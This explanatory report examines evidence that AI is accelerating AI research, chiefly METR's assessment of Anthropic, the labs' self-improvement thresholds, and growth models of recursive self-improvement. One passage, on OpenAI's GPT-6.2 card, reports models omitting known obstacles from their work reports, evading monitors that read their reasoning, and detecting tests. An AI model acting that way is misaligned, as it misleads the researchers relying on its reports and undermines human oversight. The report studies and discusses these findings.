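The fullest attempt to combine these methods is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

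Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR also saw staff surveys and the scores of unreleased models, but did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before. That claim is broader than METR's finding, and METR is uncertain how far the gains extend beyond tasks with clear goals and gradable answers.

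METR's baseline starts in March 2024, around the time of the earlier field-wide acceleration that Epoch AI detected. If Anthropic's models followed the same pattern, METR's doubling started from a pace that was already fast by historical standards.

#### How solid is the 1.9?

METR's main AECI estimate is that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9 times, Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at the old rate in one year. As Brinsa explains, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't cover the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale, which matter at least as much:

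| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Most of the alternatives fit the data about as well as the main analysis, and their lowest estimates show hardly any acceleration.

METR offers two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The first explanation would be worse for the main estimate, because it could make the later rise look steeper than it was. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could have had the same effect.

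It was also possible that Anthropic had made one big jump and then carried on at its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*) thinks the public models alone could support this reading, with the jump at Claude Mythos. The unreleased models make it much harder to defend, because their scores kept rising quickly. They also helped raise the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. A mixture remains possible. The forum user dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well.

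Besides the AECI, METR relied on evidence it could not publish. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation for the result.

#### What a doubling implies for researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate to ask how much faster Anthropic's researchers must have become. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

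If training compute keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, as in Anthropic's 81x example. Cotra assumes they have to improve two to three times as fast. Better algorithms require researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips doesn't change, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which is fourfold to ninefold for Cotra's range.

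Cotra estimates about tenfold, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and each new idea takes more work. This is close to the 12-fold figure in the Slack polls, but Redwood Research's guess was only half as much. The polls are too imprecise to determine which estimate is better, but they show that staff could feel many times faster while the company's models improve only twice as fast.

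#### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for most of the increase in Anthropic's rate of progress, perhaps about 80%. On the simplest reading, if the rate doubled, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase and everything else contributed 0.2, so without AI Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace.

METR reached this figure partly by ruling out other causes. Compute was the easiest to check, and ruling it out is the firmest step in the argument. Steady growth in training compute, such as a tripling every year, produces a steady rise in scores, so compute would have to grow faster than before for scores to rise faster. METR had Anthropic's compute data and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

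The same reasoning applies to headcount, since only faster workforce growth would bend the line. The public evidence is weaker here. METR reviewed the staffing data, and Cotra assumes that the workforce grew at roughly its old rate. But one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the speed-up. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI's help they now try far more ideas.

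The final step from "not compute" to "about 80% AI" is a judgment. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers saw "signs of life". If METR is right, most of the effect comes from AI helping people.

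Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, challenges the 80% directly. Training compute isn't the only kind that matters, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If AI made those researchers faster, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour<sup>0.55</sup> × R&D compute<sup>0.45</sup>

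If labour and R&D compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying this share by METR's 80% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

The objection is good, but it depends partly on what counts as a cause. If Anthropic moved chips to research because AI had made researchers faster, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. The distinction matters a lot for forecasting, because a speed-up that needs ever more chips will slow when chips run short, whereas one that comes only from better AI might not. Tadepalli also infers from Anthropic's incentives that R&D compute increased, and better data on how the company used its chips could show whether it did.

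#### The missing evidence

METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose where redactions mattered, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. A table in the assessment lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra points out that METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI are also missing.

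Anthropic said it redacted the confidential details because they could help its competitors speed up. That is a real danger, since a description of which methods worked would spare them many experiments. But METR says the redactions also leave readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

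Full access might not have settled the matter. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them.

METR disclosed two further reasons for caution. One member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. Compute allocation is one of the three measures that Anthropic says the public should be able to track.

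Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give lawmakers the full assessment without revealing the company's methods to competitors.

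## Has any company's model reached a threshold?

According to the companies, one released model has reached a threshold. In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, the lower of its two levels. That same month, Anthropic declared its own threshold met, but it based this on a forecast and did not say that any specific model had passed it. Google DeepMind has reported no significant acceleration.

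| Date in 2026 | Model | The company's finding |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Below AI R&D-4, but hard to rule out |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Below; gains above trend, credited to human research |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 | Below |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 (three models) | Below High |
| August 14 | All Anthropic models as of July 15 | Below; risk "low" |
| September 1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Below |
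| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | Below High |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | No significant "end-to-end" acceleration |
| November 9 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Below |
| A day after the Mythos 5.2 card | No single model | Anthropic declares its threshold met, on a forecast |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Below High |

### Opus 4.6 and the February Risk Report

In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, its old threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's job. It based this judgment partly on a survey of staff who used the model.

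In its first Risk Report, also from February, Anthropic argued more broadly that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR reviewed this argument using non-public material and found that the evidence did not adequately support it.

Much of the criticism concerned the survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. One problem was the small sample. If 15 employees answer such a survey and none thinks the model could replace a junior colleague, as many as 18% of all staff could still think so, at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in a small sample.

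METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. By the autumn, METR had concluded that such a speedup was probably happening at Anthropic.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it probably would have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It also relied on other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The tests are the better evidence, at least for AI research, since a company that automated its own research might not tell anyone. Anthropic planned to revise the public text, so METR updated its review to account for the expected changes. The updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reached the same verdict.

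### Mythos Preview and the question of cause

In April, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had not reached the threshold. The model's gains were above the company's previous trend, as would be expected if AI were accelerating progress, but Anthropic attributed them to human research.

The policy allows this, because faster progress counts only if AI is a plausible cause. But this means that whoever judges the cause also determines whether the threshold has been met, and most of the evidence is in the company's own records. METR later concluded that factors other than AI probably played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. This gives Anthropic's explanation some support. Mythos Preview falls between those dates, so Anthropic may well have been right, though the same explanation would have been harder to defend with each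 later model.

### What Anthropic told the public in August, and what it told METR

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models the company had on July 15, including Mythos 5 and one it calls only "Model 2". Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", a step above the "very low" it had argued for in February. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, says Anthropic seemed noticeably less confident in the rating because its best task-based tests had saturated.

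The public version acknowledged that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). It also acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR read a private version that was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

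The public sentence accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess but left out the uncertainty, which matters a great deal when the best guess is so close to the threshold. In Anthropic's 81x example, progress at 1.97 times the normal rate would make training about 76 times as effective in a year, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell 76 from 81.

Anthropic redacted METR's work for fear of helping competitors, but that hardly explains the omission. It is hard to see how a competitor could use the admission that the factor might exceed two, and Anthropic did not stop it from becoming public in November.

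Anthropic has a partial defence in the wording of its policy. According to Benzinga, the factor of two compared Anthropic's research with how fast it would have gone without AI. Under version 3.4 of the policy, progress must also be twice as fast as the best rate Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, so a factor slightly above two on the first comparison would not have been enough by itself.

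METR nevertheless concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, while agreeing that their catastrophic risk was low. Both can be true because the threshold is meant as an early warning. It marks the point where research may be starting to outpace the safeguards, and a company could pass it while its current models still cannot cause a catastrophe or its safeguards still work.

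METR published its review on November 5, 16 weeks after the date the Risk Report describes. If Anthropic was progressing at 1.9 times its old rate, as METR estimated, it made progress in those 16 weeks that would previously have taken about 31. It had also released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. The review could therefore correct what Anthropic had told the public about its July models, but it came too late to affect how the company used them.

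### Mythos 5.1

On September 1, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It put Mythos 5.1 below the threshold for the same two reasons it gave for Mythos 5. Anthropic had not observed a "sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its own progress, and the model was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, "especially relatively senior ones".

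The supporting evidence included examples of the model falling short of human researchers, an internal test called CoBench, and the trend in the AECI, Anthropic's combined benchmark score. METR also tested the model, and Anthropic reported that the results were consistent with its own assessment.

Anthropic's reason about replacement is strong, because the company considered the model "well below" its human researchers and METR's later assessment supported that view. Its reason about acceleration is weaker because it does not quite match the policy. Version 3.4 covers a doubling that Anthropic observes *or expects*, but Anthropic's reason covers only what it had observed. The term "AI-attributable" also suggests a higher standard of proof than the policy's, which requires only that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling.

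The difference could decide whether the threshold has been met. If progress is 2.1 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the rate to about 1.9 times its old level. That falls short of "AI-attributable 2×" read literally, but under the policy's own wording the doubling would count, provided the trend also pointed to further acceleration.

In the same card, Anthropic confirmed that its other category for autonomous AI, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, applies to Mythos 5.1 and some earlier models. Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk in this category from "very low" to "low" after incidents during cybersecurity tests. The category took over dangers such as sabotage inside the company from AI R&D-4, so Anthropic has for some time considered a threshold reached for those dangers.

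### The dispute over Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's published figures for the research speed-up moved closer to two times after September. Mowshowitz traces them from at least 1.5 times in the Opus 5.5 system card to about 1.7 times in the card for a Haiku model. METR estimated 1.9 times in November. The increase overstates how quickly research was speeding up, because part of the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 came from adding internal models to the data.

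Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, Cotra reported on November 6. The wording is odd because the threshold includes forecasts, so if Anthropic expected its progress to double soon, and the other conditions held, it had already met the threshold. However, "may" leaves room for doubt, and companies have legal reasons to warn investors about things that might never happen. Cotra compared METR's findings with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She was giving her personal opinion and had not seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

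On November 9, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again one model with two sets of safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model had helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. In the system card, Anthropic still placed the model below the threshold.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, called this gaslighting, because only days earlier METR had estimated that AI research at Anthropic was going about 1.9 times as fast, and potentially up to three times. He agreed with the card that the model fell short of Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons and, tentatively, that the risk from misalignment was low. But he thinks all these decisions are based on "vibes", because Anthropic collects a lot of data, sees the numbers go up and then decides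 whether the new model feels different enough.

The strongest reply is that METR did not measure quite what the policy describes. The policy requires double the fastest sustained rate of progress, but METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If the fastest sustained rate was 10% above that average, METR's central estimate would fall from 1.9 to 1.7. The estimate also applies to well-specified tasks, and Anthropic could argue that progress on open-ended work has been slower. Even without these adjustments, the central estimate is below two, and some of METR's alternative analyses show hardly any acceleration.

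This is a good reply to the claim that Anthropic had already *observed* a doubling, but it is weaker against the claim that Anthropic *expected* one. By November the company had seen its estimates rise for months, knew how its unreleased models scored, and had told investors that the threshold might be imminent. The next day's declaration settled this part of the dispute. As Zinner pointed out, the card and the declaration can both be true, since the card concerns what Mythos 5.2 can do and the declaration concerns what Anthropic expects from later models.

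Mowshowitz was therefore right that Anthropic was at its threshold, even if the card was right about the model. The problem is partly that a system card describes one model, while the acceleration test is about the whole company's rate of progress, to which many models contribute, including some unknown to outsiders. Anyone who read only the card would have concluded that Anthropic was still below its threshold, which would have been wrong within a day.

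The forecast also makes it less clear what Anthropic must do next. The company has to commission an outside review if a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model past the threshold. It could argue that no existing model is past the threshold, although that would defeat the purpose of allowing forecasts. Its next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027.

### OpenAI's first High rating

OpenAI rated none of the GPT-5.6 models High for self-improvement in July and kept GPT-6 Astra below High in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra High and Sol below High. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first model with this rating that it is "deploying externally", so it must have judged every model it released earlier,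 including GPT-5.5, to be below High.

The word "externally" leaves open whether an unreleased model reached High first. Some evidence suggests that one did, or that OpenAI's rating was late. According to the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers. That same month, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below High. But if the mid-career engineer in OpenAI's definition of High earns about as much as a researcher, the agents' work was already worth more than one such assistant for every researcher.

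OpenAI used GPT-6.2 Astra internally before release, which may explain some of the difference. How the agents' work was valued could also explain it. If OpenAI counted the cost of hiring people to do everything the agents did, the total would include work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for admitting that Astra was High "rather than dodging". The rating did not delay the release, since OpenAI's framework requires only stronger security at this level. OpenAI reported going somewhat further by strengthening its protection against misaligned behaviour by its own models. Mowshowitz thinks the new measures are "not nothing" but doubts that they would be enough when it mattered most.

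Other results in the card give him some reason to worry. Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning in some tests, and it showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. These are bad traits in a research assistant. If a model doesn't report that half the data from an experiment was missing, other researchers may build on a wrong result.

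Like the GPT-6 Astra card, this card lists tests for Critical abilities in biology but none for self-improvement. By November, OpenAI therefore had a model at High but no designated test for Critical, the level that would trigger a halt.

### Google DeepMind's result for Gemini 4

In its October report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration. This finding is about research as a whole, so it could be true even if AI has made coding at Google several times faster.

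The result is hard to compare with Anthropic's, because Google DeepMind's framework does not put a number on "substantial" acceleration. Google's models may also be helping less with its research, since Naam's rough estimates of the longest tasks AI can reliably complete in real work were shorter for Google than for OpenAI.

### Thresholds that changed as models approached them

In all these cases the developer decided whether it had reached its own threshold, using evidence that outsiders could see only in part. METR came closest to being an independent judge, but it reviewed the August Risk Report as part of a wider study that depended on Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of that report. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so and thought it should at least do so next time.

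Anthropic also changed the test while it was assessing models against it. In February, it removed the AI R&D-4 threshold within three weeks of admitting that it was hard to rule out for Opus 4.6. In April, the month of Mythos Preview, it specified that a doubling meant faster progress in AI capabilities and not just more productive researchers. On July 8, one week before the cut-off date for the August Risk Report, it excluded cases in which AI only keeps progress from slowing down. Each change removed an easier threshold or chose a stricter reading.

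Mowshowitz had predicted in August that companies would change a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless. Anthropic's changes fit that prediction, but a more charitable explanation is that people often discover what is wrong with a definition only when they apply it to a borderline case. Such cases appear when models get close to the threshold. Anthropic published its reasons for most of the changes, and the distinction between productivity and progress is real. It also later declared the threshold met under the strictest wording it had used, which a company that only wanted to avoid the label would not have done.

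OpenAI is the only one of the three companies to have placed a released model at one of its thresholds for automated research. Its definition has not changed since April 2025, so its ratings for July, September and November are at least comparable, even though the phrase "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" is vague. In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed its example of a doubling, before the models that might have tested it arrived.

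Outsiders now have a harder time telling whether Anthropic's models can do an entry-level researcher's job, because the company's policy no longer includes the AI R&D-4 threshold, which required Anthropic to decide. In September, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing its researchers, "especially relatively senior ones", which implied that the model was closer to replacing junior staff. Under the policy in force at the start of the year, Anthropic would have had to decide whether the model could do an entry-level researcher's job and, if it could, publish a written case about sabotage.

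## Could faster AI research sustain itself?

It could, but nobody has shown that it will. AI research would sustain its own acceleration if progress kept speeding up even after a company stopped adding people and chips. Some published estimates suggest this would happen and others suggest it wouldn't, but most are too uncertain to rule out either answer. METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, but this doesn't settle the question because Anthropic's staff and computing power were growing the whole time.

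### The growth model

Economists who study AI research usually start from a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technology in general. It has two main quantities. A is the efficiency of AI methods, so if A doubles, a company can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. R is the research effort. The model says that

growth rate of A = c × R<sup>a</sup> × A<sup>−b</sup>

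where c is a constant. The exponent a describes how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because people who work on a problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. For example, researchers once got an easy gain by removing duplicated text from training data, but they can't get that gain twice.

If people do all the research, steady progress takes more and more of them. If AI does it, better methods also supply more researchers, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers when A doubles. R then grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

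growth rate of A = c × A<sup>a−b</sup>

If a is larger than b, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. If b is larger, each one takes more. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months:

| | a − b = 0.2 | a − b = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | 1.15 times |
| 2nd doubling | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| 3rd doubling | 9.1 months | 15.8 months |
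| 5th doubling | 6.9 months | 20.9 months |
| 10th doubling | 3.4 months | 41.8 months |
| First ten doublings together | 5.8 years | 20.2 years |

Ten doublings make AI methods about 1,000 times as efficient in both cases. In the first case, the doubling times shrink so fast that their sum, 1 + 0.87 + 0.87<sup>2</sup> + …, approaches a limit of about 7.7. Since the first doubling takes one year, all the doublings, however many, would fit into about 7.7 years. In the second case, the sum has no limit, and efficiency keeps rising forever but ever more slowly.

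### Why the model breaks down

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares the result of infinite efficiency in 7.7 years to the infinities in physics, which physicists take as a sign that a model has left something out. The result is not a forecast, and Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes it will happen. The model might fit well for years, but something it omits must become the dominant factor before the 7.7 years are up.

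The equation leaves out the time it takes to train a model. It treats progress as continuous, but a new model can't do any research until it has been trained. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the "generation time". He proves that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, no matter how much each generation improves on the last. In the first column of the table, the eleventh doubling would take three months, and some training runs already take that long. Better methods could shorten training for a while, but Ord expects the generation time to reach a minimum.

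Progress could still be extremely fast at that minimum. If every generation took three months and doubled efficiency, efficiency would grow 16-fold a year. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up while machines replaced people, continue at a fast but steady rate, and then level off. The limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data might cause it to level off, possibly far below the highest intelligence physically possible.

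He also warns that efficiency is different from intelligence. Even with unlimited computing power, today's methods might not produce a system that is good at tasks with no clear way to grade the answers.

### How a fixed supply of chips caps the gain

AI systems that do research need chips to test their ideas as well as to think. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its R&D computing power for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments.

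Suppose half of a project's time goes into thinking and coding and the other half into waiting for experiments, and neither can replace the other. If today's labour and computing power both count as 1, then

speed of research = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ labour + 0.5 ÷ computing power)

If computing power doesn't increase, Amdahl's law limits the gain from adding labour. A hundred times the labour makes research 1.98 times as fast, and unlimited labour would at most double its speed.

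This cap would also break the loop. Once research effort is close to its maximum, R stops growing with A, and only the difficulty of finding new ideas still changes the growth rate. Even with the values from the table's accelerating case (a = 0.8, b = 0.6), each doubling would take about 1.5 times as long as the last. Whitfill and Wu likewise conclude in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the process cannot sustain itself if research needs labour and computing power together.

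But labour may be able to replace some computing power, for instance if researchers think harder and run fewer, better experiments. If, with a fixed number of chips, the speed of research instead grows with the square root of labour, a hundred times the labour makes research ten times as fast, and there is no upper limit on its speed. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

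More efficient methods also let experiments use less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if better software alone can sustain the acceleration, hardware limits won't stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. However, some improvements appear only in large models. According to research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, pre-training methods became 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. A company without new chips might therefore run thousands of small experiments and learn little about its biggest models. But companies have had little reason to look for methods that work at small scale, because they could buy more chips.

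In practice the supply of chips isn't fixed. The world's AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI brings in money to buy more chips. This wider loop is slower because it depends on customers, investors and chip factories.

#### Tasks that only people can do

Human work can limit research in the same way. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do, and lets people move to the second kind as AI takes over the first. By his formula, if AI could do half of the tasks, unlimited AI labour would raise research output at most about sixfold over what people could do alone. If AI could do 90% of them, the limit would be about 370-fold.

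The acceleration can therefore continue only if the share of tasks that only humans can do keeps shrinking fast enough. This alone isn't sufficient, because if AI learned new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same number of AI researchers, running on the same chips, would have to cover more kinds of work.

### Estimates of the return to research

Nobody can observe a or b directly, but their ratio is easier to estimate. If progress is steady, growing effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, so a times the growth rate of R equals b times the growth rate of A. The ratio a/b is then the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Economists call this ratio the return to research, and it is above 1 when a exceeds b.

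Tadepalli estimates that AI has been getting about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the staff of leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. This puts the return at 1.07, barely above the line. He compares his result with estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, Ege Erdil and colleagues, and Forethought:

| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
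| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Forethought | Several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models lies entirely above it.

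Tadepalli's second condition, that AI takes over human tasks fast enough, looks easier to meet. He uses METR's time horizons to estimate how fast the share of human-only work is shrinking, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of what remains. This gives a return of 3.45 on the second condition, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. He assumed that horizons double every 131 days. Kinniment and colleagues have since reported a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days), which would make the condition even easier to meet.

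Tadepalli drew his inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He stresses that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The result depends mostly on how fast AI is becoming more efficient, and published estimates of that differ by a factor of ten. No draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest gains.

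The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it may overestimate acceleration. It may also underestimate acceleration, because it leaves out AI with better judgement than any human researcher about what to study.

### The paper behind METR's July note

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists led by a METR researcher, reach a more sceptical result. They calculate the strength of the whole loop by multiplying three numbers:

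1. the return to research, which they put at 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year;
2. the rise in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is largely unknown;
3. the effect of better methods on that index, which they put at 6.5.

The loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1, so the second number must be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by more than about 15%.

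The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% a point, and the economists think even this is very likely too high.

Their verdict depends heavily on the inputs, however. They list another estimate in which efficiency grows tenfold a year once all stages of training count. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, by contrast, put the true gain in researchers' productivity at about 1.6-fold when staff were reporting fourfold, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Putting these figures into the economists' formula gives four different strengths for the loop:

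| Gain in researchers' productivity | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| 1.6-fold | 0.19 | 0.40 |

Only the most favourable combination exceeds 1. But these figures are averages since early 2025, and the economists think the effect of each extra point has been rising. If productivity doubled over the next four points, it would rise by 19% per point, above their threshold. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research may be lower than 1.

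A feedback loop with a strength below 1 can still speed up progress a great deal. At a strength of 0.56, a 1% improvement leads to a further 0.56%, then 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. The doubling that METR measured at Anthropic could come from a loop too weak to sustain itself, as long as the number of people and chips keeps increasing.

In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks and could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

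### Those who expect rapid acceleration

Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's assessment of Anthropic supports part of his case. Lorica reports that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the details.

Todd's view shifted as the evidence changed during 2026. In the spring he argued that a 1.6-fold gain in researchers' productivity would speed up AI progress only about 1.2-fold, because research also needs computing power. He said the next one or two big releases would show whether Claude Mythos was an exception. Anthropic's later models kept scoring above the old trend. In November Todd extrapolated the company's data on automated research and projected that Claude would lead most internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly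 all of it by the end of that year.

Earlier forecasts were more cautious. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which combines chips and better methods, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa used a simple model to project that AI R&D would be 99% automated in about 2032. In May, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Anthropic says that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

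All these forecasts depend on whether AI can do the last tasks as easily as the first. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "growth spurt" that ends when AI has improved everything it is good at improving. For example, if code running on a chip already reaches 50% of the maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. METR found a similar pattern in July when it paid for agents to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but roughly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept finding more improvements. Newer models may get further before their progress stalls.

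### Those who expect people and organisations to set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI will transform society and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. But they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the speed of technical progress. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well find drugs faster but clinical trials still take years, so faster cures also require better ways to test drugs. Two of the three had compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

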